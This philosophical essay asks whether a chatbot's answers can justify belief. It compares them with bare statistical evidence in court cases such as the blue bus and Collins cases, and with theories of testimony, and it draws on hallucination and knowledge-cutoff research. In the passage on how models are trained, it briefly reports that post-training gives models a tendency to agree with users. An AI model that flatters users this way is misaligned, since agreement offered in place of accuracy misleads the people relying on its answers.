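# Can a language model's word justify belief? Statistical evidence, testimony and trust in model answers

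## What is it to believe something because a language model said so?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that generates text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts like the date of a battle, the dose of a drug or the name of a minister. The replies are mostly accurate, but some are false, and the false ones read just as smoothly as the true ones. Whether a user is justified in believing them is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of belief. A similar problem arises in law, where courts hesitate to find someone liable on statistics alone, even when the statistics make liability very probable. Language models learn statistical patterns in text, so one may wonder whether their answers have the same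 weakness that courts find in bare statistics.

### Belief and credence

To believe something is to take it to be true. Philosophers distinguish belief from credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but has a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and only about 0.9 in the second. Belief is coarser than credence because a person either believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement.

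People sometimes say they believe something when they only think it likely. Before the 2016 US election, many people would have said they believed that Hillary Clinton would win, and some of them meant only that she was the favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reserves the term "outright belief" for something stronger, close to being sure.

Many philosophers think that evidence can justify a high credence in a claim without justifying outright belief in it. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, someone who holds a single ticket should have a credence of 0.99 that it will lose. Yet it seems wrong for them to believe outright that it will lose, and if they did, they would have no reason to keep the ticket. Jackson also retells a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara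 were present. The owner knows nothing about either of them except that men steal phones ten times as often as women. The statistic supports a credence of 10/11, about 0.91, that Jake took it, but Buchak holds that the owner should still not believe that he did. Other philosophers reply that belief never requires more than a high enough credence.

The difference matters in practice because people tend to stop inquiring once they believe something. Someone who believes that the museum is open on Monday books the train without checking, while someone with a credence of 0.95 may also book it but has a reason to look at the museum's website first.

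### Justification and knowledge

A justified belief is one that its holder is entitled to hold, even if it turns out to be false. Knowledge requires truth, but a true belief is not always knowledge. If William becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know how the coin would land. Even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the example of a stopped clock that shows 8:14. A passer-by who has no reason to distrust the clock glances at it when the time happens to be 8:14. The passer-by's belief is justified and true, but it is not knowledge, because it is true only by luck. Epistemologists call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had already described thirsty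 travellers who walk towards a mirage and find real water there, hidden under a rock.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, and their disagreement affects when a language model's answer can justify one. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. On that view, a model's accuracy could justify its user's beliefs even if the user had never thought about it. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is, in some sense, inside the believer's mind. On their view, the model's track record adds no justification by itself; the user needs some evidence of it.

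### Taking a source's word

We form some beliefs by looking, remembering or inferring, and many others by accepting what people tell us. Someone who believes it is raining because a colleague said so, without going to the window to check, is relying on the colleague. Philosophers call this way of forming a belief testimony, whether or not it happens in court.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out one account of what the hearer is doing, on which the belief rests on an implicit argument:

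1. This speaker is telling me that *p*.
2. This speaker, or people like this speaker, have generally been reliable about things like *p*.
3. So the speaker is probably reliable on this occasion.
4. So *p*.

The third line of the argument includes the word "probably", but the fourth line omits it. Theorists of testimony disagree about whether hearers need any such argument, but anyone who trusts a source purely on its record has to move somehow from the qualified claim to the unqualified one.

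The same argument works for sources that are not people. A cook can infer that an oven thermometer's present reading is accurate because its past readings were. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues class beliefs that come from a chatbot as a kind of instrument-based belief, but they stress that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, holds a conversation. Vandenburgh finds the comparisons with instruments and with human speakers both imperfect, because engineers understand thermometers far better than anyone understands a trained model, and nobody can hold a model to account as they can a human speaker.

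Vandenburgh's definition of trust avoids choosing between them. On this definition, to trust an algorithm in the sense that concerns epistemology is to treat its output as sufficient for belief. That is a fair account of believing something because a language model said so. The user reads the reply and believes it without opening the cited page, redoing the sum or asking anyone else.

### What would have been the case

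Several accounts of what bare statistics lack depend on what would have happened had things been different. To assess an everyday claim such as "If she had left five minutes later, she would have missed the train", people picture a situation as much like the real one as possible apart from the late start, with the same timetable and the same walk to the station. A situation in which the railway was never built is irrelevant. Philosophers call situations that are relevantly similar to how things actually are "nearby possible situations" or "nearby possible worlds".

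The stopped clock shows why this is useful. Suppose a working clock beside it also shows 8:14, so a glance at either gives the passer-by the same true belief. The passer-by could easily have come six minutes later. The working clock would then have shown 8:20, while the stopped one would still have shown 8:14.

We can use such situations in two ways. We can ask what the person would have believed in the nearest situation where the claim is false, however distant it is. Or we can ask whether a belief formed in the same way would be false in any situation close to the actual one. An improbable situation can still be close. A ticket in a huge lottery is very unlikely to win, but it would have won if the balls had tumbled slightly differently. A situation in which Canberra is not the capital of Australia is further away, because more than a century of Australian history would have to have gone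 differently.

### How a model produces an answer

Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, give a plain account of the machinery. A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; 1,000 English words come to about 1,300 tokens. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the error, and repeats the exercise across the whole collection. The probability that the model gives to a passage of *n* tokens is the product of these single steps:

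P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The result is a base model, which continues a text the way texts in its training data tend to continue. After "The capital of Australia is", it assigns most of the probability to "Canberra", because that is what writers put there.

Developers then train the model further, using ratings that people or other AI systems give its replies. This second stage turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, and it removes many falsehoods, including common misconceptions. One side effect, according to Sharpton and colleagues, is a tendency to agree with the user.

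To answer a user, the software builds a reply by drawing one token after another from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the likeliest token, which is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. Many assistants can also search the web or open documents while answering, which is called retrieval. Sharpton and colleagues treat retrieval as the normal case for the assistants that researchers use. The software adds the text it finds to the user's question, and the model draws on both for its reply. Retrieval removes some errors but introduces others, since a model can misread a good source.

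Heersmink and colleagues call a language model a statistical prediction engine. This is correct, since a reply is a draw from a probability distribution that training has fitted to text, but the description is too broad to settle how much a reply should count as evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so knowing that a model works word by word is about as informative as knowing that people talk that way.

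Their paper also gives an example of how bad a predictor can be. Trigram models, the standard tool of the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can use only "out of" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A current model uses the whole sentence and has no such difficulty. Both are statistical predictors. Still, the label "statistical predictor" points to a real worry, which is that pretraining aims at plausible text, and plausible text can be false.

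### Three questions

How far the two diverge depends on the fact in question, and three examples cover most of the ground.

Question A is about the capital of Australia, which countless texts state. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, all of which appear many times in the training data.

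Question B is about the birthday of an obscure person, which appears in the training data at most once. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Fluent false statements like these are called hallucinations.

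There is a mathematical reason to expect them. No pattern in other people's birthdays helps with this one, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a result that the later papers extend. Roughly, for arbitrary facts of this kind,

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, as base models' probabilities tend to. Finished assistants need not make these errors, because later training can teach a model to output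 "I don't know".

A fact that appears once in the training data may also pose a different problem from one that never appears. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models store rare and popular facts at similar rates, but produce the rare ones on request much less often. A fact that was never in the data cannot be stored. The difference between A and B is also gradual. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines the size of a model and the frequency of a topic in a single formula for factual recall. Repetition does not guarantee accuracy either. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models have been notorious for inventing them.

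Question C is who holds an office that may have changed hands since training. Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. If a model's training data end in January 2026, the texts overwhelmingly name her as the current mayor, so the repetition that helps the model answer A can lead it to the wrong answer on C.

Telling a model today's date helps less than one would hope. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) prompted fairly small open models with phrases such as "In 2021 there" and recorded whether the next verb was in the past or present tense. The year at which the tense switched was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the models' answer to a direct question about the current year in 94.6% of trials, but it moved the tense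 switch to the intended year in only 1.7%.

Retrieval is the obvious cure for C, provided that the model searches. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models from the first half of 2026 on people who had died or left office after the models' training data ended. Six had their provider's own search tool. At high reasoning effort, these six correctly reported the change in roughly 90% to 99.5% of cases when asked directly whether a person still held a post. Accuracy fell by a median of 15 points when the change mattered to a request but went unmentioned, as in a request for leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on their cities' behalf. In a parallel test that logged every search, typically about half of the failures over offices occurred because the model never explicitly checked whether the person was still in post.

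Suppose that a user has excellent evidence that a model is right 95% of the time on questions of a certain kind. The user asks one, gets a name or a date, and has no other information. A credence of 0.95 in the answer looks entirely reasonable. But the model's track record would have been the same whether this answer was right or wrong, and nothing in the wording of the reply shows which it is. It is therefore unclear whether the user may simply believe the answer, or only believe that it is probably true.

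## Why do courts hesitate to decide cases on statistics alone?

Much of the debate about bare statistics goes back to a car accident in Winthrop, Massachusetts. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. The bus did not stop. She remembered it as a "great big, long, wide affair", which was not enough to identify it, and there were no other witnesses. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a licence to run a bus line on Main Street.

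The timetable also supported her claim. One of the company's buses was due to leave Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute run via Main Street, so it should have been on the road at about one o'clock, going in the right direction. But private and chartered buses could use the street too. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, which took the decision away from the jury, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). Justice Spalding wrote that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured the claim that the bus was the company's, but that this was not enough.

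Spalding took the principle from an earlier Massachusetts case. Even if coloured cars made in the current year outnumber black ones, a court may not find on that basis that an undescribed car from that year is coloured. Likewise, it may not infer that a particular man died of something other than cancer just because only a minority of men die of it.

### The standards of proof

The ruling seems to conflict with the standard of proof for civil cases, which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities. As the philosopher Martin Smith notes in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, any textbook on evidence law explains this standard as a requirement that the claim be more likely true than false:

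P(claim | evidence) > 0.5

Betty Smith's evidence appears to meet it. Anyone who had to bet on whose bus it was would have bet on Rapid Transit.

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The English judge Alfred Denning said in 1947 that such proof need not reach certainty but "must carry a high degree of probability". On that reading, the criminal standard is also a probability threshold, much higher than 0.5, and strong enough statistics should be able to meet it.

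The Massachusetts court understood preponderance differently. Quoting the earlier case, Spalding wrote that the evidence must make a claim appear more probable "in the sense that actual belief in its truth" exists in the minds of the tribunal, even if some doubts linger. The court therefore required belief, not just a credence somewhat above one half. This doesn't explain the ruling, because courts often form beliefs on evidence that could easily mislead them.

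The real case is also an imperfect test of the textbook standard, because nobody told the court what share of the buses on Main Street at that hour belonged to Rapid Transit. Philosophers and legal scholars have therefore invented cases in which everyone agrees on the numbers.

### Blue buses and stolen televisions

In the best-known of these, a bus causes harm on a city street and nobody sees whose it is, but 90% of the buses in the area that day belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Smith thinks it would seem palpably unjust to hold the company liable purely because of its market share. Yet a court would normally find the company liable if an eyewitness testified that the bus was one of theirs and nobody contradicted the testimony. Eyewitnesses make mistakes and sometimes lie, and Smith thinks this one is less than 90% likely to be right. If so, the court accepts testimony that carries a greater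 risk of error than the statistical evidence it rejects.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases in which a finding against the Blue Bus Company has a 30% chance of being mistaken. In one, the evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses. In the other, an eyewitness who is 70% reliable identifies the bus as the company's. Here, "70% reliable" means that about 70 out of every 100 such identifications, made under similar conditions, are correct. (If it meant that she names the right company 70% of the time, whichever company's bus goes past, the cases would not match, because in a town where the company owns 70% of the buses, her identification would raise the probability that the bus was the company's to about 84%.) Despite the equal risk of error, courts will base a finding on the eyewitness, while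 in most jurisdictions it is unclear whether they would even admit the market share as evidence.

Writers on the subject call the market share statistical evidence and the eyewitness report individual evidence. Other examples of individual evidence are a surveillance video and the defendant's gun at the scene of the crime. Enoch and colleagues warn against mistaking a new name for the problem for a solution, which is a risk in saying that only the eyewitness's report is about this particular bus. The bus belongs to the group of buses in the area, 70% of which are the company's. It also belongs to the group of buses that this witness would identify as the company's, and 70% of those are the company's too. The proof paradox is the problem of explaining why membership of the witness's group can support a verdict when membership of the other group cannot.

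Smith describes a criminal version, in which a hundred people carry televisions out of an electronics store during a riot. The cash register shows that only one of them paid, but it issued no receipt. The police stop Joe with a television from the store and know nothing else about him. The probability that he stole it is 0.99, but convicting him would be a serious wrong. Now suppose that only one television is missing, a witness names Joe as the thief, and the police find the television in his possession. This might be enough for a conviction. The witness could still be lying and have planted the television to frame Joe, and Smith suspects that the probability of Joe's guilt is below 99%. Anyone who thinks 99% is about right can increase the number of looters until guilt is more probable in the first case than in the second.

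Smith based the example on cases from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen and the legal scholar Charles Nesson. In Cohen's case, known as the gatecrasher paradox, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence of whether he paid. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 0.501, just enough to meet the civil standard of proof. In Nesson's case, all but one of 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not take part, so the probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.96.

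In these cases the same evidence counts equally against everyone in the group. If it were enough to win a lawsuit, the rodeo's organisers could win a thousand of them, 499 against people who had paid. This is disturbing, but the difference between statistics and testimony is less sharp than it first seems. A court that convicted a hundred people in unrelated cases, each on evidence that was 99% reliable, should also expect to have convicted about one innocent person. But if it convicted all hundred people from the electronics store, it would know for certain that one of them was innocent.

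### Two real cases that fit less neatly

Writers on the proof paradox often cite a robbery case from Los Angeles as an example of courts' suspicion of statistics. In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car, which a Black man with a beard and moustache was driving. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description, but the witnesses' identifications of them were weak. The prosecutor therefore called a mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself, for a partly yellow car, a man with a moustache, a woman with a ponytail, a woman with blond hair, a Black man with a beard,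 and an interracial couple in a car:

1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000

The prosecutor told the jury that there was therefore only one chance in 12 million that the couple were innocent. The jury convicted them, and Malcolm Collins appealed.

The Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six probabilities. He also had not shown that the characteristics were independent, and some obviously overlap, since men with beards often have moustaches. No formula could rule out the possibility that the witnesses had described the robbers wrongly.

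Even if the figure of one in 12 million were correct, it would be the chance that a random couple fits the description, which is not the chance that a couple who fit it are innocent. Suppose that there are 12 million couples who might have been in the area. On average one of them will fit the description. Given that at least one does, the chance that there is another is

(1 − 2/e) / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.42,

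where e is about 2.718. The court reached a similar figure, of over 40%.

The main problem in *Collins* was that the statistics were bad. The judges saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics, although they also said that Collins should not have had his guilt "determined by the odds". The case gives good reason to check where a number comes from and what it measures, but it is weaker evidence that courts would reject a sound statistic that made guilt very probable.

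A Michigan case seems to point the other way. In 1974, ice fell from a passing truck and smashed a car's windshield, and Joyce Kaminsky lost her right eye. The truck was yellow and had the logo of the rental company Hertz. Hertz owned about 90% of such trucks, while licensees, franchisees and buyers of old Hertz trucks owned the rest. The trial court gave judgment for Hertz without a trial because it thought any verdict against the company would rest on guesswork. The Michigan Court of Appeals disagreed in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (1979).

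The court only sent the Hertz case back for a jury to decide, though Smith writes that it found Hertz liable and others have presented the case as one won on statistics alone. The agreed 90% figure mattered to the judges because it meant nobody could say the evidence showed that Hertz did not own the truck. But they put more weight on the logo. They thought a company that lets trucks carry its name on public roads should be treated as their owner unless it can show otherwise. Hertz, unlike the injured couple, also had the business records that could settle who owned the truck. And two witnesses had followed the truck for about two miles without seeing any other name on it, although Michigan law required large vehicles to display their owner's name. As Smith says, evidence can include a percentage without being purely statistical.

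### Outside the courtroom

The puzzle also arises outside court. Smith imagines someone uninvolved in any proceedings against Joe who tells his family and employer that he is a thief, based only on the 99 stolen televisions. Smith thinks this is as unjust as a conviction. Even silently believing it would do Joe an injustice, though he would never find out. Someone with only this evidence may believe that Joe very probably stole the television, but is not entitled to conclude that he did. They could conclude this if an eyewitness swore to having seen him do it.

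This looks like the case of the missing phone, where the owner could be confident that Jake had taken it but, according to Buchak, could not believe that he had. In both examples, though, the belief is that somebody did something wrong. Perhaps we hesitate because the belief seems unfair to Joe or Jake, and the evidence has no special defect.

Lotteries avoid this complication because they involve no accusation. Enoch and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, you hold a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. In the second, your ticket had a better chance, perhaps one in a thousand, but you check the winning numbers in the newspaper and see that yours didn't win. Newspapers occasionally print the wrong numbers, so suppose that, given the original odds and the chance of a misprint, the probability that your ticket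 won is also one in a million. Most people would say that the newspaper reader knows the ticket lost, while the person who has only the odds does not. Enoch and colleagues trace the difference to what each person would have believed if the ticket had won.

One objection is that the probabilities are not really equal. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything they know. If an honest eyewitness can give a listener knowledge that Joe stole the television, this fact becomes part of the listener's evidence, and its probability given that evidence is 1. The statistics leave it at 0.99, so the testimony makes Joe's guilt more probable than the statistics do. Smith replies that this does not help with trials, where rules of procedure determine what counts as evidence. The objection also assumes that testimony can give knowledge where statistics cannot, which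 is much of what we wanted to explain.

### Experiments on jurors and lotteries

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share these reactions. He asked mock jurors to decide a case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog. The woman was colour-blind and could not say whether the bus was blue or grey. One group read that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Another read that an attendant at a weigh station had recorded a blue bus shortly before the accident, and that such records were wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus had killed the dog at about 80% on average. But only 8.2% of those who read about the traffic found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those who read about the attendant's record.

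In another version, an official compares tracks from the scene with the tyres of every bus. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reprints the wording. Each company has ten buses, and the tracks match eight of the blue ones and two of the grey ones. Eight of the ten matching buses are blue, which again gives a probability of 0.8. This evidence comes from the scene of the accident, so it is hard to dismiss as a fact about traffic in general, but most of Wells's participants still would not find the blue bus company liable. They were much more willing to do so when the official, using a technique that was right 80% of the time, said he believed a blue bus was responsible. Wells concluded that people distinguish between an 80% chance that something is true and a statement, based on evidence that is 80% reliable, that it is true.

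Chatbot users usually get something more like the second of these, a definite answer from a source with a certain track record. Jurors also seem to care little whether the source is human. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) added a condition in which a computer program reached the conclusion about the bus. According to Tripp's summary, participants accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. The best-supported explanation in the experiments was that jurors are less willing to find a company liable when they can easily imagine that the other company's bus did it, but this accounted for only part of the effect.

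The reluctance also weakens as the probability of liability rises. In a later study by Wright and colleagues, 30% of mock jurors found the company liable when bare statistics put that probability at 80%, and 63% did when it was 99.9%.

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017), in *Lottery judgments*, surveyed the public about the lottery cases. They recruited 500 people online for two surveys and kept the answers of 437, excluding those who failed comprehension questions, answered unusually fast or slowly, or were ineligible for other reasons. In the first survey, Harry has a ticket with a one in 14 million chance of winning. He missed the evening news, where the winning numbers were announced, but believes from the odds alone that his ticket has lost. Most participants (83%) said he was justified in believing this. When Harry had watched the news and heard that his numbers did not match, 96% said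 so.

The second survey also asked whether Harry knew that his ticket had lost. Although 90% of the answers called his belief justified, 81% denied that he knew. When the chance of winning fell from one in 10,000 to one in 10⁸⁰, the share who said that Harry knew rose only from 14% to 17%, while the share who thought his belief justified rose from 82% to 97%.

Ordinary people therefore agree with most philosophers that the odds alone do not give Harry knowledge, but disagree with those, such as Martin Smith, who think the odds do not even justify his belief. One suggested explanation was that people confuse "the ticket has lost" with "the ticket has very probably lost". To test this, the researchers first asked some participants whether Harry would be justified in believing that the ticket had very probably lost, and then whether he would be justified in believing outright that it had lost.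 This made no significant difference. With only the odds to go on, 82% of these participants called the outright belief justified, compared with 84% of the others.

Ebert and colleagues do not think this refutes the philosophers, who generally admit that their view is counterintuitive and offer arguments for it. But it means that nobody can defend the view simply by appealing to common sense. The surveys are also of limited use for thinking about language models, because Harry's ticket always had at least a 99.99% chance of losing, and few sources of any kind are that reliable. Ebert and colleagues regretted not having asked about a lottery with, say, a one in five chance of winning.

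### Epistemic and practical explanations

Enoch and colleagues distinguish two ways of defending the courts' reluctance. The epistemic explanation is that statistics support belief less well than individual evidence does, even when the probabilities are the same. For example, statistics might never justify belief, or might justify it without giving knowledge. The practical explanation is that the two kinds of evidence are equally good guides to the truth, but courts should treat them differently for other reasons.

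Most of the reasons legal scholars have given are practical, according to *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article which argues that statistics should be enough for a verdict in both civil and criminal trials. One is that statistics make the risk of a wrongful conviction obvious. In Nesson's prison case, anyone can see that a convicted prisoner has a 4% chance of being innocent. The risk may be greater when a court relies on an eyewitness, but nobody can put a number on it. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro considers the claim that a legal system should not announce that it is willing to convict despite acknowledged uncertainty. He points out, though, that it is hard to see why a risk should be morally worse just because it is more visible.

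Enoch and Fisher combine the two approaches in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*. They argue that an epistemic weakness explains why people distrust statistics in court, but that the effect of verdicts on people's incentives justifies courts in refusing such evidence.

Enoch and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether the explanation is practical or epistemic. Practical reasons depend on what trials are for, so if they explain the problem, it will probably be peculiar to the law. If the same problem arises outside court, the explanation is more likely to be epistemic. The lottery cases are good evidence of an epistemic difference for knowledge. They are less clear evidence of one for justified belief, since most people think the odds do justify Harry's belief. Part of the reluctance to condemn Joe may still be about fairness to him.

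For someone reading a chatbot's answer, it matters which explanation is correct. A user who asks for the date of a battle has no defendant to wrong, no public to reassure and no verdict that might change how bus companies behave. If courts refuse to rely on a market share only for these reasons, the user has no reason to doubt the date on the same grounds. Users can still have practical reasons for caution. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong date, and a deli's poor record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches even if one doesn't believe that today's are bad. But these reasons depend on what the user stands to lose rather than on how the law treats statistics.

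An epistemic explanation of the courts' hesitation would apply to anyone who forms a belief. If a 90% market share cannot justify a juror in believing that the bus was blue, then a model's 90% accuracy on historical dates may not justify a user in believing a date it gives. That would follow only if relying on a model's answer is like relying on the market share, and in some ways it looks more like relying on the eyewitness.

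## Can a model testify if no one stands behind its words?

The eyewitness in the blue bus case testifies under oath, the company's lawyer can question her, and she may go to prison if she lies. Nobody can question or punish a market-share statistic, and nobody can punish a language model either. So although a chatbot's reply reads like testimony, it may be worth no more than a statistic of the same accuracy. That depends partly on why we are justified in believing what other people tell us.

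### Why believe what people say?

Reductionists, who trace their view back to David Hume, think that a hearer needs good reasons, independent of testimony, to regard the speaker as reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes global reductionists, who ask for reasons to think that people in general tell the truth, from local reductionists, who ask for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. For example, if a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer has more reason to trust him if she has seen the puppies he announced before.

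The local version suits language models better, because a model that is nearly perfect on national capitals can be very unreliable on the birthdays of obscure people. But its requirement is hard to meet. Most people who think a model is good at history got that belief from published test results or from friends, which is also testimony. They can check some answers themselves, by running the code or going to the station to check a train time, but a model's good record on train times is poor evidence that it is reliable about medieval battles.

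Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think that we may believe what we are told unless we have a reason to doubt it. This explains why a visitor to a new country can accept a stranger's directions to the hotel. Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. A base model has no disposition to tell the truth, since it is trained to produce plausible text. Later training does favour true answers, but anyone who defends trust in models on that ground is giving a positive reason for it, as reductionists require.

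Critics also say that default trust makes people gullible. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook that aliens have dropped. It is written in what looks like English and says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt this, but it would be silly to believe it. Someone who had never heard of chatbots would be in much the same position on first using one. But most users today have heard that models make things up, which gives them a reason to doubt an answer, at least where the facts are obscure.

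An anti-reductionist can reply that users do not believe everything they read. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works out how much this could help. Suppose that a fraction *a* of a model's statements are true, and that a user correctly tells true from false with probability *b*, believing what seems true and ignoring the rest. Then the probability that a statement the user believes is true is

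ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a model that is right only 60% of the time and a user who judges correctly 90% of the time, this comes to about 93%. The result depends heavily on the user. It drops to 69% if the user judges correctly 60% of the time (*b* = 0.6), and to 60% if the user is guessing. Iizuka warns that we may not detect a chatbot's falsehoods as well as we detect a person's. A nervous liar might hesitate, but a chatbot gives a hallucinated date in the same tone as a correct one.

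On the assurance view, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open gives you a guarantee, and that guarantee justifies your belief. Defenders of this view think that reductionists and anti-reductionists both overlook the guarantee, and that it is not evidence. A fingerprint in the shop is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it, but nobody can assure someone of something by accident. If models have no intentions, they cannot give assurances, so their answers cannot justify a user's belief in this way.

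Lackey objects to the assurance view with a case of eavesdropping. Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the shop is open, and she believes it too. She knows as much about your friend as you do, so her belief seems just as well justified as yours, even though your friend didn't assure her of anything. If the shop turns out to be shut, your friend might owe you an apology and wouldn't owe Evelyn one, but that has no bearing on whether the shop is open. A chatbot user could likewise have good reason to believe an answer that no one has assured them is true.

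### Knowledge from a source that has none

Lackey herself thinks we learn from what speakers state, whatever they believe. Her main example is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to fourth-graders. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She still teaches her pupils, accurately, that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Because knowledge requires belief, Stella does not know this, but it seems that her pupils can come to know it from her.

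If so, the case refutes the transmission view, on which testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. On this view, testimony is like memory, because nobody can know something today by remembering it if they never knew it before. If models know nothing, the transmission view would also mean that nobody can learn from them by testimony.

Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, extends Lackey's argument to AI. In his example, a man has had muscle weakness and bouts of paralysis for five years. His partner enters his symptoms and scans into a medical chatbot, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The diagnosis is right. Baggio thinks the chatbot has the same role as Stella. It has no beliefs about medicine, but it can give others knowledge because it handles medical information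 reliably.

The example is less clear than Stella's because the doctors could run an antibody test, whereas Stella's pupils had only her word. If the doctors ran the test, they may know the diagnosis from it and have got only the idea from the chatbot.

Someone might also object that Stella is only a conduit and the pupils really learn from the textbook. Lackey replies that a creationist could have written the textbook too. But this reply doesn't refute the weaker principle that somebody at the start of the chain must have known. Biologists know how humans evolved, and many people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a hallucinated birthday doesn't come from anyone who knew it. Baggio rejects even the weaker principle as a general rule for AI, citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which worked out structures that no biologist had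 known. AlphaFold is a good example of learning something new from a machine, but its predictions look more like an instrument's output than like testimony.

Stella's case therefore shows that a source need not believe what it states. Fluency alone is not enough, though, because her pupils can learn from her only if she sticks to the textbook. Lackey herself does not count machines as testifiers, because she holds that testimony comes from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals.

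### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a model's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a human takes responsibility for it. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which people are answerable for what they assert. Someone who says that a pipe is made of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and has to give reasons if challenged. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to leave, has not really asserted it. On their view, machines cannot assert anything, and so cannot testify, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.

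If no one stands behind its words, a model resembles Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot does not know that red things are coloured, and it is not committed to anything. Unlike the parrot, chatbots can state that a red thing is coloured and cannot also be green. Sparrow and Flenady reply that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light or be held to account for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to rest on accountability.

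Brandom allows that someone who hears the parrot can infer that something red is in front of it, because the squawk and the colour reliably go together. He compares the parrot to a measuring instrument. This matters for users because the squawk would go with the colour even if nobody vouched for the parrot, and anyone who noticed the pattern could rely on it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that this person is now vouching for the parrot and is responsible if it is wrong. That seems right, but it is a claim about blame and does not make the squawk worthless as evidence. They even accept that a person with a record of sound judgement can sometimes vouch for a machine just because they have seen it be reliable over time, without being able to explain how it works.

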